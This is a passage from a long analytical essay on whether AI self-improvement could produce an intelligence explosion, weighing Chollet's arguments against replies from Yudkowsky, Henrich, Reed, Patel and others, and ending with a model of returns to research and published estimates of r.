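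Great achievement can be rare among gifted people even if being gifted is a huge advantage, as a made-up example shows. On the usual scale, about one person in 2,300 has an IQ of 150 or more, which would be about 3.4 million people if that rate held worldwide. Suppose that a thousand living people have won some great prize, and that half of them belong to this group. Only about one in 7,000 members of the group has then won the prize, but each member is still more than 2,000 times as likely to have won it as a person outside the group. Measuring the advantage requires comparing gifted people with everyone else, which Chollet's argument does not do.

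Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, partly agreed with Chollet. He accepted that some individuals have changed the course of history, but thought that intelligence alone was rarely the reason. He cited William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. A program that scored 300 on an IQ test would not impress him much either. But he argued that simulating a population of average people, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up scientific discovery. He didn't expect progress to happen this way, because he thought people would keep using better tools to build still better ones. His example is still awkward for Chollet, because an AI could gain from speed and numbers even if a high IQ were worth nothing.

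In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky objected mainly that people differ too little from one another to show what a very different mind could do. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, and for genetic reasons it could not have contained much complex machinery that other brains lack. If a new mental ability needed ten parts, and half the population had each part, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex abilities therefore tend to be either universal in a species or absent from it, and the remaining variation is mostly in size and detail.

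He also asked what von Neumann's career could tell us about the abilities of a much greater mind. A mind with a hundred times von Neumann's brain, thinking a million times faster, might be able to do a great deal that people can't, or hardly more than people do. Von Neumann's career might look much the same in either case, so it is weak evidence about which is true. Human careers also depend on many things besides ability. One commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* gave social class and motivation as examples, and noted that these either don't apply to a computer or would count as part of its intelligence.

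The story of the patent clerk has a further weakness as an argument about AI. If gifted people achieve little because they never meet the right problem, the remedy is to give them one. An AI company can assign its best system to AI research on its first day, run many copies and give each a different part of the work. Chollet would reply that something else then becomes the bottleneck. That may be true, but one has to examine the particular system to find its bottleneck. Another commenter in the thread remarked that, by the reasoning of the factory example, a faster processor could not speed up a computer unless its owner also bought a better keyboard and mouse.

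### Chimpanzees

Comparing humans with chimpanzees covers a wider range of minds than comparing people with one another. Humans share 95% of their genetic material with chimpanzees, according to MIRI's reply, but even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets. Someone who inferred the limits of intelligence from the most gifted chimpanzee would have ruled out the Moon landing. Most of Chollet's claims about context also apply to chimpanzees, which have bodies and environments and are part of larger systems. None of that stopped humans from becoming far more capable. Anyone who argues that a machine can't greatly surpass people therefore has to explain why the same argument wouldn't show that people can't greatly surpass chimpanzees.

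Chollet's partial answer is that people reached the Moon with the help of knowledge accumulated over thousands of years, so the gap between humans and chimpanzees is not just a gap between two brains. But chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't learn to read or do algebra, although the same culture surrounds them. Both culture and a brain that can absorb it are necessary, so a better brain could matter a great deal in an environment that already offers a lot to learn.

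Chollet saw no sign that today's environment offers more opportunities than people have the cognitive potential to use. Yudkowsky asked whether that meant technology would be no more advanced in a hundred years than it is today. If it will be more advanced, there are opportunities that nobody has yet taken. Even if people can take them only in sequence, because each discovery makes the next one possible, a faster mind might still move through the sequence sooner.

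### Extended intelligence

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, give a more careful academic version of the premise, without the claims about IQ. They argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, not to the agent alone. The context may include physical surroundings, other agents, tools and language. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. A disposition is a tendency to do something in the right conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when struck.

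In this argument, a disposition belongs to the smallest system that would actually show it. A battery, a wire and a socket together will light a bulb screwed into the socket, but no one or two of them will, so the disposition belongs to all three. The argument then turns to three people with Alzheimer's disease. Otto sets out for a museum in Manhattan with no aids and takes wrong turns, but he eventually gets there because the regular street grid limits how lost he can become. Notto has a notebook of directions and gets there more reliably. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods, where there is no grid, and can only wander. If a person could navigate independently of the surroundings, Wotto could do it too. The ability must therefore belong to the person together with the notebook, the streets or both.

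Barack and Jaegle discuss what they consider a profound objection. A plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen, but nobody thinks carbon dioxide is part of the plant. The street grid may likewise be something an intelligent person needs, rather than part of what is intelligent. They answer that the system includes only things that matter for some kinds of task and not for others. Otto needs oxygen for everything he does, so oxygen is outside the system, but he needs the grid only to find his way, so the grid can count as part of it. They admit that this test will not settle every case. It also gives some strange results. A tennis player needs a ball for tennis and for little else, so the ball would seem to count as part of what is good at tennis.

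Even if they are right, their thesis does not limit AI much. They conclude that artificial general intelligence "in the strict sense" is impossible, because no agent performs well regardless of its context. The strict sense is intelligence that is general without any qualification, not the ability to match people at human tasks. They also conclude that no single scale can rank agents across contexts. If two tasks count equally, an agent that scores 1 on one task and 0 on the other ties with an agent that scores 0.5 on both, and a different weighting would put one of them ahead. But an agent that scores lower on every task ranks lower under any weighting. When they consider a machine that beats the smartest human at everything people now do, they argue that comparing it with today's people would be unfair, because the technology behind it would also have changed the context in which people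 work. They don't argue that the machine couldn't be built. Their objection is to how the machine is described, and it gives no reason to expect the machine to arrive slowly or to have little effect.

Context clearly matters to today's AI. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness. But this also shows how quickly a context can improve when it consists of software. Barack and Jaegle themselves recommend that AI researchers improve contexts as well as algorithms. An AI that did AI research could do the same, which would give it a second way to improve AI.

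### What Chollet's later definition gives up

In 2017 Chollet wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and tied intelligence to a specific problem. His 2019 definition averages over a range of tasks, and a system can be more or less general within that range. He still denied that any intelligence is universal. People cope badly with shapes in four dimensions, for example. When they look for the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. But these examples show the limits of people, which a machine need not share.

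He also gave up much of the support for the stronger claim. In 2019 he acknowledged that the theorem treats all problems as equally likely and that the tasks that matter in our universe don't fit this assumption, which was the core of Yudkowsky's objection. He saw no reason in principle why humans should be the most efficient learners possible, and he accepted that a system that learned more efficiently or had a wider range would be more intelligent than people. The octopus example also lost its importance, because he now considered built-in expectations about the body too specific to be of interest for human-like AI, unless someone wanted to build an artificial human body.

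The definition also fits poorly with his remark on the AI Podcast that intelligence is not a property of a brain in isolation, in the way that height is a property of a building. His formula gives a score to a system, and ARC-AGI treats differences in scores on the same puzzles as differences between the models. Intelligence is still relative to a range of tasks, which comes from outside the system. But once a developer has fixed that range, one system can be more intelligent than another within it, and a better "brain" is one way to make it so.

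### How much experience a mind needs

The 2019 definition keeps a weaker form of the premise, that a general learner needs some experience before it can do well on a specific problem. Yudkowsky accepted this weaker form as a mathematical truth. Better software can't remove the need for experience. Laplace's rule, for example, gives no information about a particular coin without data from some tosses.

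A learner that depends on experience may still need only a little of it, and may get it quickly. Yudkowsky wrote in MIRI's reply that if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, it would be hard to see why that mattered. With Laplace's rule, a dozen tosses give a rough estimate of a coin's bias and a couple of hundred give a good one. Two hundred tosses take a little over three minutes at one toss a second, and a fifth of a millisecond at a million tosses a second.

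GPT-6 Astra's play in the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that AI can now handle some unfamiliar settings with as little new experience as people need, though only after an enormous amount of training. But a company pays for that training once and can then copy the trained model, whereas every person has to learn from birth.

Some kinds of experience cannot be sped up in this way. A program can test a change to its own code in seconds, but nobody can learn a drug's ten-year effects in much less than ten years. AI research includes both quick tests on small models and large training runs that last for months. The environment would therefore slow a self-improving AI to the extent that its research depended on the slow experiments. Neither the theorem nor the octopus example establishes how much it would depend on them.

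## The argument that culture, not brainpower, limits AI design

An AI designing a better AI has to start from what people already know about computers, mathematics and machine learning. In his second premise, Chollet argued that this accumulated knowledge matters far more than the ability of any one mind that uses it.

In the passages that MIRI's reply quotes, Chollet wrote that children who grow up outside human culture "don’t develop any human intelligence" and can no longer acquire language when they return to it. A gifted person 10,000 years ago was not much better off, with one language of perhaps 5,000 words, no writing and few mental challenges. That person had much the same brain as a modern engineer, but lacked the engineer's books, computers, mathematics and internet. No individual, he argued, could build a superhuman AI from nothing: "It is civilization as a whole that will create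 superhuman AI". In his view, the resulting AI would be as limited on its own as a single person. It would contribute to civilisation, which would go on improving AI as before.

### Isolated children

Chollet acknowledged that the evidence about such children is scarce. There are few recorded cases, and observers usually could not tell whether a child already had a disability when its family abandoned it.

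Yudkowsky accepted the observation but not what Chollet inferred from it. The visual cortex also fails to develop properly without light in childhood, but that doesn't mean the knowledge of how to see comes from the light. Evolution tends to rely on whatever is always present, and human children have always had other people around them. Their dependence on upbringing therefore doesn't show how much of their intelligence comes from outside. Nor does it show that every mind has to work this way, since engineers use wheels and steel skeletons, which evolution never produced.

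This reply does not refute most of the premise. Even if a designed mind needed no upbringing, it would still need a great deal of knowledge to do AI research, and people took thousands of years to acquire that knowledge.

### Cumulative culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives better evidence for the importance of culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argued that humans owe their dominance to cumulative culture, which means learning from one another so well that knowledge builds up over generations beyond what anyone could work out alone. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Local Aboriginal people ate a fern called nardoo, which is harmful unless prepared properly. The explorers copied only part of the method, and Burke and Wills died.

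Henrich also argued that a society can lose skills if it becomes too small. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains in older Tasmanian sites but not in the most recent ones, and when Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians used far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich explained this with a model in which everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the last one. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The average skill then changes in each generation by

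> β × (0.577 + ln N) − α

Here N is the number of people, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much the copies vary. A larger population has more chances of producing someone who surpasses the old master. If α is 9 and β is 1, skill holds steady in a population of about 4,550. With 4,000 people it falls by 0.13 per generation, and with 40,000 equally clever people it rises by 2.17.

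Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed this history in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016). They argued that the evidence doesn't support a general link between population and technology, and Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because other food was easier to get. But even if the model fails for Tasmania, it shows what cumulative culture depends on. The main obstacle is α, the loss in copying. A computer can copy a trained AI model exactly, so for such copies α is zero and progress depends only on finding improvements.

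### Hanson and Chiang

The economist Robin Hanson applied a similar idea to AI in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about "foom", slang for a very fast takeoff. Yudkowsky (2017) recalled in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that Hanson thought a system's basic design, or architecture, mattered little compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised components. In this account, Hanson expected many companies to develop these components and sell them to one another, so no single laboratory would get far ahead.

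Hanson also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. He thought that humans made a one-time gain when their brains became able to accumulate culture. If so, the gap between chimpanzees and people doesn't show that another improvement in brains would bring an equally large gain. This is a better reply than Chollet's, because it explains why a small change in the brain once mattered so much and why another might not. But exact copying might be a second gain of the same kind, since it would let knowledge accumulate without each generation relearning it.

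In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang brought the argument to a wider audience in 2021 with his New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang questioned the assumptions behind the idea that programs could endlessly design better versions of themselves. He held that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole, not in individuals. De Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, mostly agreed with that description but rejected Chiang's conclusion, since there may be more than one route to a smarter machine.

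De Vries has a point, because Henrich, Hanson and Chiang describe how knowledge has grown among people, who learn slowly, communicate through speech and writing, and die. Their account may be correct and still not apply to machines. Go, a board game people have studied for centuries, provides a test.

### AlphaGo Zero

Human players learn Go from teachers and records of old games. Even the most talented person would be unlikely to beat a professional after working out all the strategy alone. The first version of DeepMind's AlphaGo also began with records of human games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself, at first with random moves, and learned from the results.

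According to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, and after 36 hours it was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After the three days, it beat that version 100 games to 0, though the older version had needed months of training and much more hardware. In a longer run, AlphaGo Zero took 21 days to match AlphaGo Master, a stronger successor to that version, and 40 days to surpass every earlier AlphaGo.

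So a machine can do without an entire human tradition, at least in one field. Yudkowsky counted this against Hanson because AlphaGo Zero's design was simpler than its predecessor's and used neither human knowledge nor a market of components. gleech noted another result from DeepMind's paper, that AlphaGo Zero's first choice matched the human professional's move in only about half of all positions. This figure doesn't show how much of the human tradition was wrong, because where the two differed, the professional may have played a bad move or one that was equally good.

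However, AlphaGo Zero gained its skill through fast play rather than efficient learning. It played about 19 games a second. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many games as it did in training. AlphaGo Zero was therefore a poor learner by Chollet's later definition, which divides skill by experience, but it could make up for this by practicing so quickly.

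Most research offers no such practice. Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, and a program can tell who won. A drug researcher has no exact simulation of a patient, and a scientist choosing a question may not learn for years whether it was a good one. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system, but noted that people also had all the information they needed and still took centuries to reach a level that a machine passed in days. He wrote that anyone who wanted to keep Hanson's position could now say that the rest of the world contains facts that are hard to learn however fast one thinks. People defend the premise in roughly this way today.

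In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo observed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 fitted the same pattern, with a simple general design and a lot of computing power beating many specialised programs. This supports Yudkowsky's view of architecture, but the models also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which supports Hanson's view of the value of accumulated knowledge.

### Kasparov against the world

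Yudkowsky also questioned whether a civilisation must outperform a single mind. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played one game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with guidance from four strong players. Kasparov won, although his opponents together had thousands of times as much brain matter. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky concluded that human minds combine inefficiently, probably because speech carries so little information between them, and that a machine would therefore not need a thousand times the power of one brain to beat a thousand brains.

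The game is weak evidence about culture because Kasparov had himself learned from generations of chess players. He also found the game hard, and said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into another. Working together had made the crowd far stronger than most of its members. The game does show that one mind that has absorbed a tradition can beat a large group drawing on the same tradition.

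Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov at chess in 1997 undermines Chollet's inference about AI design, from "no individual has done it" to "no AI can do it". Deep Blue could not have won if a civilisation's best effort always set the limit for a single system, so Chollet needs a reason why designing AI is different from playing chess. It is also unclear what counts as a single AI. A company can run many thousands of copies of one model, and Yudkowsky saw little practical difference between a hundred agents and one if they pursue the same goal. Even if Chollet is right that only a civilisation can improve AI, those copies could make up most of that civilisation.

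### Researchers sped up a thousandfold

Chollet wrote that "our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". To test this, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, but who had ordinary computers and could not do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI would progress about fifty times as fast. If the computers were a thousand times faster instead, he guessed it would progress at most five times as fast.

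At fifty times the normal speed, a decade of research would take ten or eleven weeks. But these figures are guesses. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for computers, so a fiftyfold gain is possible only if thinking originally took about 98% of the research time. If it took half the time, the gain would be just under twofold. Yudkowsky expected the researchers to adapt by running smaller experiments that finished sooner. His estimate depends on how much they could learn from those experiments, which is part of the wider dispute about whether computing power is a bottleneck.

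But even a twofold gain would contradict Chollet's sentence, because the researchers would already have today's science, software and training, and the gain would come entirely from their faster brains.

### Culture that a machine can absorb

Developers train a large language model on more text than any person could read in a lifetime, so it has absorbed much of written culture before it begins work. When Chollet wrote his essay, people could still picture a new AI as something like an isolated child, with a powerful brain and no upbringing. Chollet had also noted that scientists need longer and longer training as knowledge grows, and that their fields become narrower, but a company can copy a trained model without repeating the training.

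Copying could matter even more if AI learned while it worked. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, imagined copies of one model doing different jobs throughout the economy and pooling what each learned, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world at once. He thought it might quickly become a superintelligence even if nobody improved its algorithms further, and called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In Henrich's terms, the copies would form a culture of millions in which almost nothing is lost when members learn from each other.

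Today's models lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience after training. Patel compared the way they learn on the job to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, each of whom plays once, writes notes for the next and leaves. No set of notes will let a beginner play well at the first attempt. He repeated the comparison in August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, where he still treated continual learning as a future development. He also distinguished updating a model for one customer from merging many such updates into a shared model, which may be harder.

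The saxophone example also points to a gap in the first objection. Written culture leaves out much of what skilled people know, because they learned it through practice.

### Practice and missing data

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that it will then become superintelligent in other fields from inside a data centre. He argues that AI cannot become good at most work without practice, and that the data it would need for practice comes only from doing the work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An isolated AI that kept improving its test scores would only seem to approach superintelligence.

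Reed infers that AI needs practice from how uneven its abilities are. Models can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise law. Much recent progress comes from purpose-built training exercises. One supplier says an engineer spends about a week building an exercise to correct a single failure in a leading model. Reed thinks companies would not need to do this if models generalised well from what they had already learned.

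For most jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no step-by-step record of someone doing the job. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

He considers three ways around the problem:

- **Learning from less data.** Reed doubts that algorithms have improved much in this respect, and attributes most of the gains to better data. In any case, a model that needs a thousand times less data still learns nothing if there is none.
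- **Simulation.** An AI can't tell whether its simulation of an unfamiliar job is accurate. And some of the information doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows what customers will choose until someone offers them the product.
- **A better learning algorithm.** The AI could invent a way of learning quickly after it leaves the data centre. But Reed asks how it could compare such algorithms without a realistic variety of problems to test them on.

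Reed still expects superintelligence to come, either through slow and expensive use of AI in the real economy or from AI companies that rebuild parts of the economy for themselves.

A reader who replied to Reed raised the possibility of grokking, in which a neural network that has only memorised its training examples suddenly begins to handle new ones after much more training. If general ability can jump like this, a model might not need data from every occupation. The reader admitted that nobody knows where the threshold would be, so the possibility is not yet a reason to expect a jump. The reader also thought companies could collect enough data from the industries where deployment is easiest.

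Even if Reed is right, deployment could be fast once it starts. A million copies working full time would together gain more than 19,000 years of experience every week. But businesses would first have to let them do the work, and the copies would still have to wait for results that take years to appear, such as whether a new company survives.

### Learning on the job

The argument from practice also conflicts with Chollet's forecast of human-level AI within years. People need practice too, but they don't need a purpose-built exercise for every failure. A machine that learned the way people do could learn a job in months and then pass the skill to its copies. So human-level AI in Chollet's sense would remove much of the obstacle Reed describes.

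Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, saw the same conflict in the plans of AI companies. He asked why they spend so much teaching models to use particular programs if a human-like learner is near. He described a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel replied that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for every such small task, which may differ from one laboratory to the next.

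Kokotajlo disagreed with Patel mainly about timing. In a reply to Patel's first essay, reprinted in thezvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he argued that once AI can write code better than people, research will speed up so much that an advance due in 2032 could arrive in 2028. Patel later answered that it is implausible that an automated researcher without a child's learning abilities would discover how to learn from experience. This answer is somewhat persuasive but not decisive, because people often design machines that do things they can't do themselves.

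Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether learning on the job is so different from current training. People notice whether something went well and adjust, and a model could do the same. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed more examples, but that both weaknesses were matters of degree and were shrinking. The programmer Vitalik Buterin thought the limitation might last only until someone found the right trick, as had happened with training models to reason step by step.

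In his full reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while AI companies would soon use 10²⁷ to train a model, equivalent to more than 3,000 lifetimes. If AI could learn as much as a person from each experience, with as little computing, it would become vastly superhuman almost at once, but the change would be slower if such learning took much more computing. He expected AI that used far more data and copied the results to automate AI research fully before it matched the best human learners.

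In December 2025, Patel doubted that continual learning would cause a runaway advance. He expected it to improve gradually over five to ten years, with rival companies copying each step. He also expected diminishing returns, because a thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work and the next thousand would learn less. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site replied that research has so many rare problems that even the billionth copy might find something new. By August 2026, Patel had moved partly toward this view. He predicted that the returns to being ahead would accelerate, since the best model would attract more work, learn more from it and improve further. This process would reinforce itself, but it would need customers as well as computers.

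### Fields with automatic checks

The premise is weakest where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. A program can score a game of Go, run tests on code or verify a formal proof, so AI can practise these tasks millions of times inside a data centre. Progress on such tasks has been fast. Planned Obsolescence (2026) made forecasts in January and by early March considered the one about software tasks clearly too cautious. A prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal later came into doubt too, though Planned Obsolescence found that case more ambiguous.

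Automatic checks can be wrong even in these fields. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems. Managing a company or negotiating a treaty has no comparable check, and the real outcome may come too late to be much use as practice.

A computer can measure whether a new AI method reaches the same score with less computing power, so AI could improve its own efficiency largely by itself. It is harder to measure whether a higher score means the model will be better at unfamiliar jobs. An explosion in general ability might therefore need far more from the outside world than an explosion in efficiency, which might need little.

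The two could still be connected if AI used the checkable part of research to find a better way of learning. Reed doubted whether anyone could test such a method in isolation. The ARC-AGI-3 games, which GPT-6 Astra learned to play well, are a partial answer because they are unfamiliar tasks that a computer can score, though they are much simpler than most jobs. Another reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested testing whether skill at learning carries over by checking if models trained on a wider variety of exercises pick up new tasks faster at work, without further training.

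## The argument that self-improving systems slow down

Chollet's third premise would apply even to an AI that learns as well as a person, has absorbed written culture and runs in a million copies. He argued that a self-improving system soon meets something it can't improve as quickly, and that this obstacle then limits how fast the system improves. In the passages that MIRI's reply quotes, he pointed out that self-improving systems are common. Better factory robots help to build better robots, empires use conquered land to conquer more, and investors reinvest their profits, yet none of these has grown explosively.

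On the AI Podcast, Chollet imagined a device that measures its own acceleration and accelerates further in proportion to it. In air, friction would limit its speed, and without air something else would. He called this "exponential friction". In science, he said, it means longer training, more time spent on coordination and more expensive experiments. He said this was his intuition, not a proof.

Some people who expect major changes from AI in the near term make the same argument. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts changes large enough to destabilise society within a few years. It still expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, on the grounds that loss and repetition increase as people put more computing power and AI agents on a problem.

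### The record of science

Chollet's main evidence is science, which produces tools such as computers that help with further science. He told Fridman that counts of papers and patents are misleading because they mostly track how many people work in science. He preferred a measure he credited to Michael Nielsen, the "temporal density of significance". Experts rate the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years, and their ratings are used to check whether significance per decade has risen. Chollet said this measure was flat in physics, biology and medicine, although the number of scientists and their computing power had grown exponentially.

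A note he later added to his 2012 essay cites a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Nielsen as the data. They asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades. This comparison can show whether the best discoveries have become more important, but not whether important discoveries have become more frequent, because the number of prizes a year is roughly fixed.

Chollet also told Fridman that science keeps a steady pace because researchers expect linear progress and resources adjust to maintain it, as in a market. This weakens science as a model for self-improving AI. If people invest just enough to keep up a familiar pace, past progress is weak evidence of what would happen if research effort suddenly grew a thousandfold.

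Chollet's 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming* includes a small simulation with 100 possible discoveries, each assigned a random impact and a random required effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and use them on the remaining discoveries that give the highest total impact. On average, the first researcher had an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that discoveries get exponentially harder, so exponential growth in the number of scientists produces only linear progress.

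His figures don't support that conclusion. In an exponential decline, each added researcher's impact would fall by the same fraction, but it falls by 61% and then by 21%. The figures fit much better with total achievement growing as the square root of the number of researchers. The first two researchers together achieve 1.39 times as much as the first alone, and the first three achieve 1.69 times as much, close to √2 (1.41) and √3 (1.73). This square-root rule follows from the uniform random numbers he used, and it holds for about the first 17 researchers, after which the easy discoveries run short. Under this rule, four times as many researchers achieve twice as much, so an exponentially growing number of researchers would make exponential progress at half that growth rate until they had found most of the available discoveries.

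Chollet then considered an AI that does AI research. In his model, each discovery helps the AI make the next one sooner but adds only a fixed fraction of the knowledge that the previous one did. The total gain is therefore limited, which also limits the speed-up, and progress fades to nothing. This result is correct, but it depends on the assumption that gains shrink this quickly. Chollet acknowledged that progress could be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. He also wrote that he had no data and that someone would need to collect some to test the model.

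### World output and computer chips

Yudkowsky's short answer to the claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially was that world economic output has done so. He argued in MIRI's reply that bottlenecks always exist but people work to get round them, which is why the economy did not stop growing in 1200 when it might have run out of wheat. He broadly agreed that recent science had progressed linearly, but he blamed human institutions and did not expect the same of a single unified agent. He gave no evidence that institutions were the cause.

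The growth of world output refutes the general claim that self-improving systems slow down. It doesn't show that an explosion is likely, because growth of a few per cent a year is exponential but not explosive, and it required more people and machines as well as better ideas.

Chollet and Yudkowsky could also both be right about the facts, because they measure different things. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, the number grows exponentially even though engineers achieve doublings at a steady rate. Chollet's simulation adds up the impacts of discoveries, but improvements to software often multiply. If one improvement halves the computing power a task requires and another halves it again, the task requires a quarter of the original amount. An intelligence explosion depends on how much research AI can do on a given set of computers, and multiplying gains raise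 that exponentially even when discoveries arrive at a steady rate.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the best-known attempt to measure how hard progress has become, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared the rate of improvement in several fields with the research effort behind it. For the US economy as a whole, they found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites their finding that the research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at the usual rate rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He gives a similar example from medicine, where a billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

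These figures are strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, but the chip figures also show why this does not settle the dispute. According to Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or about 22 times over the 43 years. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the number of transistors. If chips had designed their successors, and better chips had been proportionally better designers, progress would have accelerated enormously even though each step was harder than the last. In the US economy as a whole, however, research effort grew several times faster than productivity, so each doubling of effort went with much less than one doubling of productivity.

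Participants at a conference on the paper had other explanations for the falling productivity. One, which Slate Star Codex reports, is that only the best researchers make progress, and they would be in the field anyway. Five geniuses with 500,000 competent colleagues would then achieve as much as five geniuses with five. If so, counting researchers greatly overstates the growth in useful effort, and ideas may not have become much harder to find. This would matter for AI because a company could copy its best AI researcher but not its best human one.

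### A model of self-improvement

The ratio for chips suggests a way to state the dispute in numbers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research AI can do on a fixed set of computers, and let K be all the research done so far. Suppose that

> A = K^r

and that AI does all the research, so that K grows at rate A. The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

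Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. But the AI has also become twice as productive since then. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

> 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go as follows:

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New research for each doubling, compared with the last | 2.7 times | 2 times | 1.8 times |
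| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 16 months | 12 months | 10.7 months |
| Third doubling | 22 months | 12 months | 9.5 months |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, but progress slows down only when r is below 1. It is exponential when r is exactly 1 and accelerates when r is above 1. Chollet's "roughly linear pace" corresponds to r = 0.5, where each doubling takes twice as long as the last. His 2012 simulation has the same r as long as its square-root rule holds, so it supports his later forecast better than it supports the conclusion he drew from the simulation.

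The model also shows that accelerating progress can take longer to reach a given level than slowing progress. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, progress accelerates, but efficiency takes more than six years to grow a thousandfold. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, progress slows down from the start, but the same growth takes four and a half years. An r below 1 would therefore rule out an explosion, but progress could still be rapid in the first years after human-level AI.

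Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider such a case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimate that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months, and guess that fully automating AI research would at first shorten the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, efficiency grows about thirtyfold in just under a year before progress becomes much slower. If r is 3, the same growth takes about ten weeks and progress keeps speeding up.

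### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research, by comparing past improvements in software with the human effort behind them. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used an equation by Charles Jones:

> growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here, I is the current research effort and θ is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The returns to research, r, equal λ ÷ β, so r already reflects the coordination problems that Chollet and Interconnects describe. When efficiency and effort both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

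Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program that programmers frequently updated between 2013 and 2024. They measured how much less computing power each version needed to play equally well, and estimated r at about 0.83. They also made estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming and programs that solve logic problems.

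Later work has mostly focused on AI. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r for computer vision in 2025, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for vision and language models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli used the efficiency of running AI models, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Most earlier estimates used the efficiency of training models.

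| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.6 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
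| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

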